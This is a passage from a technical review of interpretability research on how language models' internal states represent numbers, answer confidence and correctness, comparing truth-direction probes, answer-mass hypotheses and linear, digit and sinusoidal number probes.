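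They then compared distances between states with distances along the curve of output probabilities. For ages, straight-line distances between states had a correlation of only 0.36 with the output distances, while distances along the curve of states had a correlation of 0.999. For months the two figures were 0.53 and 0.89. Some of this improvement comes from the method. The distance along a curve is the sum of the steps between neighbours, so if both curves pass through the ages in the same order with fairly even steps, the two sets of distances have to agree closely. Still, the low straight-line correlation shows that the distance between centroids can be a poor measure of how different two numerical answers are.

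An intervention gave similar results. Moving a state along the curve from one value to another shifted the output through the values in between. Moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between values that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more probable than any of the candidates. But the curve runs through the centroids of the values in between, so the model's response at those points doesn't show that the parts of the curve between them represent anything.

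Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined those stretches for the days of the week, whose average states form a ring. They moved the state at the weekday token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", at layer 2 of the same Llama model. The output changed in steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change between weekdays. It changed more smoothly when they moved the state at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done. To test whether locations between two days represent times of day, they added clock times to the sentence. This shifted the state by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state along the ring also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train.

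Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring consists of seven separate states. Years or ages may work differently, because there are many more of them and people often give them approximately. One could test this directly by leaving out every question answered with 1902, fitting the curve through the other years, and checking whether the states for 1902 fall where the curve predicts. Moving a state to that point should also make the model answer 1902.

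### Comparing the states after a right and a wrong answer

All of these methods use the answer the model gives by itself. Researchers can also append an answer to the question and record the state at the appended token. In one such question, someone who wants a clean car asks whether to drive or walk to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is "Drive", because the car has to be at the car wash. They run the model on the question alone, then with "Drive" added, and then with "Walk" added. At each layer they subtract the first state from the other two:

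d(right) = h(question + right answer) − h(question)

d(wrong) = h(question + wrong answer) − h(question)

These displacements can differ in length, direction or both. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and are 16 degrees apart. If they become (5, 0) and (0, 5) at a later layer, they still have length 5 but are 90 degrees apart. Measuring only how far each answer moves the state would miss this change.

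In an experiment with 300 questions from finance, medicine and transport, the displacements for right and wrong answers stayed almost the same length, while the angle between them grew through the middle layers. This held for six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and StableLM families. A seventh model, Qwen2 1.5B, showed no measurable difference, plausibly because of how it splits the answers into tokens.

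The researchers also used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the right and wrong tokens at each layer. When they appended the wrong answer, the right token's share of the two tokens' combined probability fell as low as 0.08 in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, making the wrong token 11.5 times as likely. They first took this as a sign that a model retrieves the right answer and then actively suppresses it, and suggested that this ability appears at around 1.6 billion parameters. In their revised account of July 2026, they still report the pattern but say its cause is not established. They also leave the size threshold open, because that claim relied on the Qwen model.

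The main reason for the change is that a state may reflect only the appended token. The state at that position starts out as the vector for "Walk" or "Drive", and each layer adds to it. Two states with different starting vectors can move apart even if the model has no information about which answer is right. The logit lens may give "Walk" a high score only because the researchers put "Walk" there. Appending a random word such as "Table" would help to settle this. If the state rotated in the same way and the logit lens gave "Table" an equally high score, the pattern would have little to do with wrong answers.

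The researchers also tried activation patching, copying the state at one layer from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. They measured how far the right token's score recovered, where 0 means no recovery and 1 full recovery. In Llama 2 13B, average recovery was close to 0 at all depths. In Mistral 7B, it was about 0.2 in the middle and late layers, with a standard deviation of almost 1. They concluded that no single group of layers is responsible. A third model recovered fully at every layer, but they attributed this to a fault in the code and excluded the result.

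This null result is difficult to interpret. If the answer is a single token, the two runs are identical at every earlier position. Copying the whole state at the appended token should therefore reproduce the run with the right answer from that layer onwards, giving a recovery of 1 at any layer. Copying a state from an earlier position should change nothing. A recovery near zero may therefore reflect which state was copied more than how the model processes a wrong answer.

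### How close the options are to begin with

The wrong answer that researchers choose also affects the distance between the states. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, appended a right and a wrong option to questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks. SciQ and BioMixQA mainly test scientific and biomedical knowledge, while MathQA has maths word problems and LogiQA tests logical reasoning. They measured how similar the two final states were with an adjusted cosine similarity:

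adjusted similarity = cos(h(right), h(wrong)) − average cosine of randomly paired completions from the same benchmark

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. All states from one benchmark may point in roughly the same direction, and subtracting the average corrects for this.

Right and wrong options were generally closer together in the reasoning benchmarks MathQA and LogiQA than in the factual benchmarks SciQ and BioMixQA, in versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues warn that this difference may come from how the benchmark writers built the wrong options, rather than from the models separating true from false more clearly for facts than for reasoning. A wrong option in a factual question often names a different thing altogether, while one in a reasoning question is often a near-miss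 solution with similar wording and structure. The adjustment doesn't remove this effect. It also doesn't remove the similarity that comes from sharing a question, because the random pairs combine different questions.

The same researchers trained probes to predict the correct option from the model's state just before the answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best probe beat always choosing the most common letter by 69 percentage points on SciQ and 22 on BioMixQA, but by only 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA. In the other two models, accuracy on LogiQA and MathQA stayed close to that baseline. The gap between benchmarks remained when all four used the same prompt template. Low probe accuracy doesn't show that the information is missing. Models may also need to write out intermediate steps before a state contains the result of a calculation.

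The choice of wrong option matters especially for numbers, because the states after "1902" and "1900" may be similar for several reasons. The years are close, the strings share three digits, and the model may represent both as plausible answers. Pairs such as 1899 and 1900, which are close in value but share few digits, can help separate the first two explanations. Repeating the comparison after an unrelated question would show how much of the similarity remains when neither year is a plausible answer.

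## Checking whether the geometry follows truth or the model's own preference

If researchers append a right answer to many questions, and then a wrong answer to the same questions, the two sets of states often differ on average. The difference between the averages is a direction, and its dot product with a new state gives a score:

direction = average state after right answers − average state after wrong answers

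score(h) = direction · h

Such a direction may track truth, so that 1902 scores higher than 1900 as Popper's birth year because it is correct. Or it may track the model's own preference, so that 1902 scores higher because the model gives it more probability. Models give the right answer more probability on most of the questions used in these studies, so both interpretations usually predict the same scores. Their predictions differ only when the model gives a wrong answer more probability, which is also when a truth direction would be most useful.

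### The case for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made an influential early case that the geometry follows truth. They gave Llama 2 models short statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and recorded the models' internal states at the full stop. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the states for true and false statements formed clearly separate groups.

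True sentences tend to be more probable than false ones, so Marks and Tegmark added negated statements, for which the opposite holds. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, Llama 2 70B assigns France the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on the negated statements. Probes trained to separate true from false statements transferred better. After training on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", they correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models.

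Marks and Tegmark also added the direction to the model's internal states for false statements and asked the model to label them. They scored the effect from 0, meaning no effect, to 1, meaning the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13B model, a direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. However, a direction computed from likely and unlikely nonfactual text still scored 0.70 when added and 0.54 when subtracted, which they could not explain.

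These results show that the direction tracks more than how probable the text is. The results don't rule out that it tracks the model's own judgement of what is true, because Marks and Tegmark chose statements that the models very probably understood, and on those the model's judgement matches the truth. They also left out pairs of questions and answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the answer 1902 would score on this direction when the model prefers 1900.

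*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a possible reason why a model that only learns to predict text would represent truth. It uses artificial sequences with two facts that are either both correct or both random. If the first fact is false, the model should be less confident about the second, so it predicts better if it keeps track of whether the first was true. A one-layer model learned a truth direction that tracks this. But "true" here means that a fact matches the associations in the training data, and a trained model would also favour those associations.

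In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from 50 questions by subtracting the model's internal states after wrong answers from its states after right ones. They then used the direction to choose among the options of new questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this method was correct 66.5% of the time with Gemma 2 2B, compared with 44.4% for choosing the option whose text had the highest log-probability. Accuracy fell to 27.6% when they instead subtracted the state after the question alone. The resulting direction mostly marks the presence of an answer, right or wrong.

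Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the state contains more information about correctness than the output uses. This conclusion depends on whether the log-probability of an option's text is a good measure of the model's preference, which is doubtful when the options differ in length and wording.

### Directions that change with the task

If a direction marked truth in general, one learned from trivia questions should also work for biology or arithmetic. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven datasets in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes on a model's internal state at the end of its answer to predict whether the answer was correct. In Qwen2.5 7B, probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to or from biology questions or maths problems.

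Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, and pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). Neither training on six datasets at once nor taking the best weighted sum of the six separate directions produced a probe that matched one trained on the seventh. Armstrong and colleagues found even less overlap in two small models, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15 for science questions, biology questions and questions that invite common misconceptions.

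Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, object that a general direction may exist even if a probe trained on one task fails to find it, because the probe also uses cues that only work for that task. When they trained one probe in Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, facts, logic, fiction, ethics and several kinds of lying together, it did well on all of them. But they tested it only on kinds of statements that were in its training data, so this doesn't show that it would work on a new kind.

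They also argue that the ordinary cosine is a poor measure of similarity, because it weights all parts of the state equally, even those that hardly vary. For example, the directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98. But if the first entry of the states has a standard deviation of 100 and the second of 1, and the two vary independently, both directions rank the states almost identically. Weighting each entry by its variance raises the similarity to +0.98. With this kind of weighting, similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

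So the low cosines don't prove that models lack a general truth direction, nor do they show what the task-specific directions represent. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examines wrong answers that the model strongly associates with the subject of the question. A truth direction should separate these from right answers, but methods that use internal states achieved an AUC of only 0.48–0.69 in Llama. The paper concludes that the states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject.

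### The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis

Yu and colleagues propose that such directions reflect the model's own answer probabilities. They call the set of all continuations that give a particular answer that answer's basin, so the mass of a basin is the answer mass. Their hypothesis has two parts, one about the state before the answer and one about the state after it.

The claim about the state before the answer concerns concentration, which is the probability that two independent replies give the same answer:

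C(q) = sum of m(a)² over all answers a to question q

If a model gives 1902 a probability of 0.9 and 1900 a probability of 0.1, the concentration is 0.82. If ten years are equally likely, it is 0.1. The hypothesis says that there is a direction w, the same for all questions, along which the question with the more concentrated answers always lies further:

[C(q) − C(q′)] × w · [h(q) − h(q′)] > 0

After the answer, the hypothesis compares two answers to the same question. It says that there is a direction v along which the answer with more mass always lies further:

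log( m(a) / m(b) ) × v · [h(q, a) − h(q, b)] > 0

Here h(q, a) is the average state at the last token of answer a. Each product is positive when its two factors have the same sign.

Neither formula includes a term for correctness. If they hold, a direction computed from right and wrong answers will look like a truth direction as long as the model gives the right answers more probability mass. It should separate them less well when both have similar mass, and rank wrong answers above right ones when the wrong answers have more. Yu and colleagues treat the formulas as an ideal and measure how closely four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families approach it.

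### Separating correctness from preference

To test whether a probe learns truth or the model's own preference, Yu and colleagues trained it twice with the same labels. The model assigned the right answer in each training pair much more probability than the wrong one in the aligned condition, and much less in the conflict condition. A probe that learns truth should choose right answers after either kind of training.

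All four models were tested on ARC-Challenge, BBQ (questions about social bias) and SafetyBench (questions about safety). In all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the aligned probe was right more often than the log-probability of the option text, and the conflict probe was right less often.

The states may still contain information about truth. In the conflict pairs, the right answer is always the less likely one, so a probe can succeed by learning to favour unlikely answers even if the state also contains a weaker truth signal. But if the truth signal were easier to read than the likelihood signal, both probes should have learned it.

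The effect is smaller for numbers. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct answered each GSM8K problem 128 times with written reasoning, and the probe used the model's state at the end of the final number. In the aligned pairs, the right number appeared about 108 times on average and the wrong one once. In the conflict pairs, the right number appeared 26 times on average and the wrong one 102 times. On 188 new problems, the aligned probe scored a correct solution highest 78.7% of the time and the conflict probe 70.7%, a difference of 15 problems.

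A probe that favoured rare numbers would probably do much worse than 70.7%. This probe may have found a sign of correctness that doesn't depend on mass, perhaps in the reasoning, which can affect the state at the final number. However, a solution picked at random from the 128 would be right as often as the model is, so the score may contain little information about correctness. In the four base models, the aligned probe also beat the conflict probe on GSM8K, but in Gemma 3 4B both beat the baseline.

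Another design trains the probe only on wrong answers, so it can't learn from correctness. For each of 100 questions, Yu and colleagues took the wrong answers that the model gave the highest and lowest probability, and trained a probe to score the more probable one higher. They then used the probe to choose among all the options for new questions. The table gives the percentage of ARC-Challenge questions answered correctly. The probe in the last column was also trained only on probability, but its training pairs had a large difference in probability and could include the right answer.

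| Model | Log-probability of option text | Probe trained on wrong answers only | Probe trained on large differences in mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.4 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.4 | 83.3 | 86.6 |

On SafetyBench, the probe trained on wrong answers beat the log-probability baseline by 5–15 percentage points. Its training data contained no right answers, so it can't have learned from labels to tell right answers from wrong ones. It chose right answers because the models usually prefer them.

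This weakens the argument from Armstrong and colleagues' results. Yu and colleagues took the probability masses from the option letters, with all options in the prompt. A probe that learns this preference can beat the log-probability of the option text by a wide margin, so beating that baseline is not enough to show that the state contains information about correctness that the output doesn't reflect.

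Training on wrong answers would be less conclusive for numbers, because some wrong numbers are closer to the truth than others. If Popper was born in 1902, then both 1903 and 1750 are wrong, but 1903 is closer. The model probably also prefers 1903, so a direction that tracked closeness to the truth would rank the two years in the same order as one that tracked the model's preference. Distinguishing closeness from preference would require pairs in which the model prefers the more distant year.

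### One steering vector, two effects

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's states as it runs. Yu and colleagues built one for Gemma 3 4B by averaging the differences between states after right and wrong answers. They added it at the end of the prompt and at each later position from which the model predicts the answer. They then measured how much the log-probability of each answer changed.

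On both BBQ and SafetyBench, the same vector gave the larger boost to the answer the model initially favoured, whether that answer was right or wrong. A vector that only sharpened the model's preferences, as a lower temperature does, would have the same effect.

The experiment used only one model, and the vector came only from questions where that model favoured the right answer. Ying and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Their truth directions had very little effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer. When it was already confident in the right answer, domain-specific directions increased the right answer's lead by about 0.1 in log-probability. In Rana's experiments, moving a state between answer centroids did correct wrong answers, but that method requires choosing the target answer in advance, and a vector shared across questions doesn't specify one.

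### Repeated answers and instructions to lie

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a correctness probe on Qwen2.5 7B's first answers, kept the probe fixed, and told the model to answer the same questions again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 questions the model got wrong both times, although a measure of truth shouldn't rise when an answer stays wrong. The result held for this model on questions outside the training data. Results from Llama 3 8B gave it some support, but those from four other models did not.

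Researchers can also separate truth from output by telling a model to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that when the model lied in a game, probes trained on truthful play still read the true value in the middle layers, and their readings reversed only in later layers. Whether a direction follows the truth or the output may therefore depend on the layer. The paper recommends using one fixed probe across conditions, because a probe retrained for each condition can succeed in both conditions while reading different things.

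### What a fixed list of candidates leaves out

Yu and colleagues calculate most of their probability masses over only the options in a list. Suppose a model gives 1902 a probability of 0.10 and 1900 a probability of 0.05, and spreads the rest thinly over other years. If the list contains only these two years, their masses become 0.67 and 0.33. The concentration on the list is then 0.56, although two free replies would agree only a little more than 1% of the time.

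The list also always contains the right answer, even if the model would never produce it. If the model would usually write a year that isn't on the list, the measurement misses its actual preference. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that extending their results to open questions requires better ways to group free replies by answer and estimate each answer's probability mass.

### Answer concentration for numbers and words

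The GSM8K masses come from 64 sampled solutions per problem, so they don't depend on the fixed list. Yu and colleagues trained probes to predict concentration from the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured concentration on new questions, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

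| Model | GSM8K | BBQ | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The correlation is highest for GSM8K in every model, but this doesn't show that states track preferences better for numbers than for words, because the prompts also differed. For GSM8K, the state and the replies came from the same prompt. For BBQ and SafetyBench, the state came from a prompt without options and the concentration from a prompt that listed them, so the probe had to predict a preference measured in a different context.

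Concentration also has a narrower range with two options, where it can't fall below 0.5, than with sampled numbers, which can all be different. A wider range often makes it easier to put questions in the right order. Counts from 64 replies contain sampling noise, while option scores may contain position effects that averaging over option orders doesn't remove. The GSM8K correlations come from only 200 test questions, so each is uncertain by roughly 0.07 in either direction.

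For a fair comparison, one would sample free replies to word questions and number questions alike, then score both sets again with printed options.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the state contains the number. Longer problems may produce more varied answers, so a probe could partly be detecting prompt length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts whether a model will succeed before it answers, includes useful controls. One predictor uses only the number of words in the prompt, and another uses only which words occur in it.

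### Predicting success from the question alone

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly before it answered. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each question, then subtracted the average state for questions it got wrong from the average for those it got right. They computed the resulting direction from trivia questions and tested it on other subjects, in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

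They compared it with a classifier that uses only a numerical representation of the question's text, and with the confidence the model states when asked. The table gives the range of AUCs across the six models, and an AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Test questions | Direction in the state | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
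| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On birth years, the direction beat the better of the two alternatives by 6–12 points in every model. The model's internal state therefore contains information about its chances of answering correctly that the text classifier did not transfer from trivia to birth years.

The direction may reflect the model's confidence rather than correctness. Questions to which some models replied "I don't know" lay at its low end, below other wrong answers. Wrong birth years with high scores were often only a year or a few years off, but one of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. Another example suggests that some of the labels are unreliable, because it lists 1962 as the correct birth year of the painter Kazimir Malevich, who was born in the 1870s.

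The direction failed on GSM8K even though it worked on simple arithmetic, so numbers alone don't explain the failure. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. They solved only 11–44% of the problems. A model's ability to recall facts may have little to do with its ability to do several calculations at once.

The states do contain some sign of success in maths, despite the failure to transfer. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed the direction from GSM8K itself, their classifier's accuracy rose from about 50% to 65–67%. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), a probe trained on arithmetic problems predicted success from the last prompt token with an AUC of 0.93.

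This also explains how Yu and colleagues could find a clear signal on GSM8K. They trained their probes on GSM8K problems, had the models write out their reasoning, and predicted agreement between replies, which can be high even when the replies are wrong.

Researchers could use birth years to test directly whether the direction marks confidence or correctness. They could ask the model for each person's birth year 64 times, then compare people for whom nearly all replies give the right year with people for whom just as many replies give the same wrong year. If the direction marks only confidence, both groups would have similar scores.

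## Reading a number out of the internal state

Researchers train a number probe to find out whether a state contains 1902, 1900 or no year at all. The probe takes an internal state and returns a value, whereas a direction that predicts whether an answer is right doesn't give the number. Every number probe assumes that the states for different numbers are arranged in a particular way. If that assumption is wrong, the values it returns can be inaccurate even when the state contains the exact number.

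### What each probe assumes

The simplest number probe is a linear regression. It takes the dot product of the state h with a list of learned weights w and adds a constant b:

value = w · h + b

When the numbers differ greatly in size, the probe can predict the logarithm instead:

log₂(value) = w · h + b

The first formula assumes that equal differences correspond to equal distances along the direction w, so 17 is as far from 18 as 71 is from 72. The second assumes that equal ratios do, so 17 is as far from 18 as 71 is from about 75.

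Partial least squares is a form of linear regression for states with thousands of entries. It first reduces the state to a few quantities that vary together with the number, then predicts the number from those:

t₁ = w₁ · h, ..., tₖ = wₖ · h

value = c₁t₁ + ... + cₖtₖ + b

The method picks w₁ so that t₁ has the largest possible covariance with the number. It picks each further direction in the same way, using what the earlier ones leave unexplained. The result is still a weighted sum of the state's entries, so the method makes the same assumption about 17, 18 and 71 as ordinary linear regression.

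A circular digit probe reads each decimal digit d separately. It assumes that the ten digits lie around a circle, with 9 next to 0:

P h ≈ (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

The learned matrix P turns the state into a point in a plane, and that point's angle gives the digit. For the number 17, one probe should give 1 as the tens digit and another should give 7 as the units digit.

A sinusoidal probe describes every candidate number n by a list s(n) of values taken from sine and cosine waves of different lengths. It then scores each candidate against the state and returns the one with the highest score:

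score(n) = (A s(n)) · (B h)

Here A and B are learned matrices. A long wave gives the rough size of the number, as a clock's hour hand gives the rough time. A short wave distinguishes neighbouring numbers, but it repeats, so it can't identify a number without the longer waves.

The table shows how far apart some numbers are under each assumption. For the digits, it combines the distances on the tens circle and the units circle. For the waves, it uses three made-up waves that repeat every 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers. All circles and waves have a radius of 1, and only distances in the same row are comparable.

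| Assumption | 17 and 18 | 17 and 27 | 17 and 71 | 19 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value | 1 | 10 | 54 | 1 |
| Logarithm | 0.08 | 0.67 | 2.06 | 0.07 |
| Digit circles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 2.69 | 0.87 |
| Three waves | 0.62 | 0.62 | 2.77 | 0.62 |

In all four, 18 is much closer to 17 than 71 is. In the digit circles and the waves, 27 is also as close to 17 as 18 is, but not in the other two. A small misreading of a digit could therefore turn 17 into 27, whereas a small error in a linear reading would give 16 or 18. In the digit circles, 19 and 20 are further apart than 17 and 18, because both digits change. In the waves, the distance depends only on the difference between the two numbers.

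### Early results with linear and digit probes

In 2024, Heinzerling and Inui applied partial least squares to Llama 2 13B. For each of six properties, such as birth year, population and elevation, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places. They trained the probe to predict the number that the model gave, whether or not it was correct, and measured the fit with R²:

R² = 1 − sum of (number − reading)² / sum of (number − average number)²

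A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. With seven directions, R² was 0.91 for birth years, 0.43 for elevation, and at least 0.79 for the other properties. Two or three directions in the 5,120-dimensional space were enough to get most of this accuracy.

Even with an R² of 0.91, the typical error is 30% of the standard deviation of the birth years, because the square root of 1 − 0.91 is 0.3. If that standard deviation is 100 years, the readings are typically off by about 30 years, which is accurate enough to distinguish Popper's birth year from Isaac Newton's but not 1902 from 1900.

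Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, studied numbers that appear in the prompt. They asked two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B for the sum of two numbers with 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The probes' predictions correlated very strongly with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the number.

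The strong correlation is less impressive than it seems, because the numbers range from 10 to almost 10 billion. By a rough calculation, a probe that detected only how many digits a number has would reach a correlation of about 0.995. At the first layer, the readings did mostly reflect the number of digits. Zhu and colleagues checked for this by training another probe to predict a random number of the same length. The probes for the real numbers did consistently better, so the states contain more information about a number than its length.

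The models may represent numbers imprecisely, or they may represent them in a form that a linear probe can't read exactly. The first explanation seems more likely because a small neural network with one hidden layer did no better than the linear probe.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with models' errors. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, a wrong answer such as 633 or 823 was more likely than 831 or 834. If the model worked with a noisy estimate of the value, small errors should be the most common.

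They therefore trained circular digit probes on the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on 200 numbers left out of training. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. With bases other than 10, accuracy was typically below 20%. The digits were readable even in Llama 3, which can encode three digits as one token and so doesn't have to separate them.

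Levy and Geva's experiment is evidence about the form in which models represent numbers, but it doesn't show that the value is missing from the internal state. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers around one circle was right less than 1% of the time, and they concluded that models represent digits rather than values. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so even a little noise would make the reading wrong. And if a probe can read every digit correctly, the state determines the exact value.

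### More accurate readings with sinusoidal probes

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) compared several probes on the same material, the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. The models came from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have one token, and so one vector, for every number from 0 to 999.

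Kadlčík and colleagues split the numbers into 20 parts and tested the probe on numbers left out of its training, with all 1,000 candidates as possible answers. The probe can succeed on this test only if the vectors follow a regular pattern that can be used to place a missing number. Accuracy on the training numbers would not be evidence of such a pattern, because a table that lists each vector with its number would also be right every time.

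The sinusoidal probe was almost always right. It did better than the linear and logarithmic probes, and better than a version that describes each number by its binary digits instead of waves. The choice of probe alone can therefore make precise representations look imprecise.

It doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because Zhu and colleagues tested much longer numbers in models that write one digit per token. It is consistent with Levy and Geva's accurate digit readings, because a wave that repeats every ten numbers has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, and so encodes the units digit.

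OLMo 2 32B was an exception. The sinusoidal probe did poorly on it, and its number vectors showed little of the wave pattern, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. So a poor result from a sinusoidal probe, like one from a linear probe, doesn't prove that a model represents numbers poorly.

Imprecise number vectors also explain only some arithmetic errors. Depending on the model and the task, between 0% and 41% of wrong sums and differences involved a number that the probe misread. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the vectors of these four tokens until the probe read them correctly, and the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a number vector that fits the wave pattern is also easier for the model to use.

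Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method to the internal states at every layer. Their probe learns the shape of the waves from the data:

score(n) = sum over j of aⱼ sin(fⱼn + φⱼ) × (B h)ⱼ

Each wave j has its own learned height a, frequency f and starting point φ. The probe was trained on ordinary text, such as recipes, legal documents, medical codes and word problems, and again tested on unseen numbers. In six models, its accuracy was above 90% in most cases and lowest at the first and last layers.

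In a small Llama model, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on those prompts did much worse on ordinary text. This is a reason to be careful with results such as those of Zhu and colleagues and of Levy and Geva, who used only artificial prompts.

The choice of tool also changed the result for numbers that take several tokens. Štefánik and colleagues tried to read a number's earlier tokens from the state at its last token. Their sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding token with 99% accuracy, although accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens. TunedLens, a version of the logit lens that learns a separate conversion for each layer, was only about 50% accurate and recovered almost none of the tokens that were more than two positions back. If a text contains 1902 as the tokens 190 and 2, the state at the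 2 probably still contains the 190.

Almost all of these accurate readings are of numbers in the prompt, whereas a model recalling a birth year has to produce a number that isn't there. The nearest equivalent in this work is arithmetic. After prompts such as "The result of 12 × 7 is", the improved probe could read the correct product from the state with over 80% accuracy. Neither team applied sinusoidal probes to remembered facts, so Heinzerling and Inui's rougher readings remain the better guide to what a state contains about a birth year.

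### Numbers as quantities and as strings

A language model may treat 911 as a quantity or as a string of characters, as in a phone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested which of these determines how similar models rate two numbers to be. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They then compared the ratings with the distance between the numbers as quantities and the distance between them as strings.

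The string distance is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. It is 1 for 17 and 18 and 2 for 17 and 71. It is also 2 for 17 and 99, so having the same digits in a different order doesn't bring 71 any closer. The numerical distance, leaving out a tiny constant needed for zero, is:

distance(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

This equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It is 0.06 for 17 and 18 and 0.76 for 17 and 71.

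A weighted sum of the two distances explained 73% of the variation in the ratings on average. Numerical distance alone explained 61% and string distance alone 21%. The mixture shifted with the context but always included both distances. The share for string distance rose to 31% when the prompt marked the numbers as strings of text and fell to 16% when it marked them as integers.

Marjieh and colleagues found both distances in the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B as well. They trained one linear probe to predict the numerical distance between the two numbers in the prompt and another to predict the string distance. The first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with numerical distance, and the second's had a correlation of 0.65 with string distance. The first probe's predictions also had a correlation of 0.39 with string distance, but some overlap is inevitable because numbers that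 are close in value often share their first digits.

The mixture can lead to wrong choices. In one test, a model had to choose which of two concentrations, 685 or 791 parts per million, was closer to a required 785. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly chose the number with more matching digits in 37% of such cases, and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the Llama model did so 47% of the time, hardly better than guessing. This suggests that a model that gives a birth year as 1802 instead of 1902 may have confused two similar strings rather than estimated the century poorly.

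### Edits that change the number in the answer

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe reads. Heinzerling and Inui tested this by adding multiples of a birth-year direction to the states around the person's name, in five neighbouring layers. The table shows the year that Llama 2 13B then gave for Popper's birth. A strength of 1 or −1 corresponds to the most extreme values in the training data.

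| Strength of the edit | First direction | Fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Larger edits generally produced later years. For 100 people left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between edit strength and year averaged 0.84. The fifth direction controlled the year most reliably, keeping the years almost perfectly in order, although the first direction predicted the year best. Along the first direction, the answer fell to 1619 and then rose again with a stronger edit.

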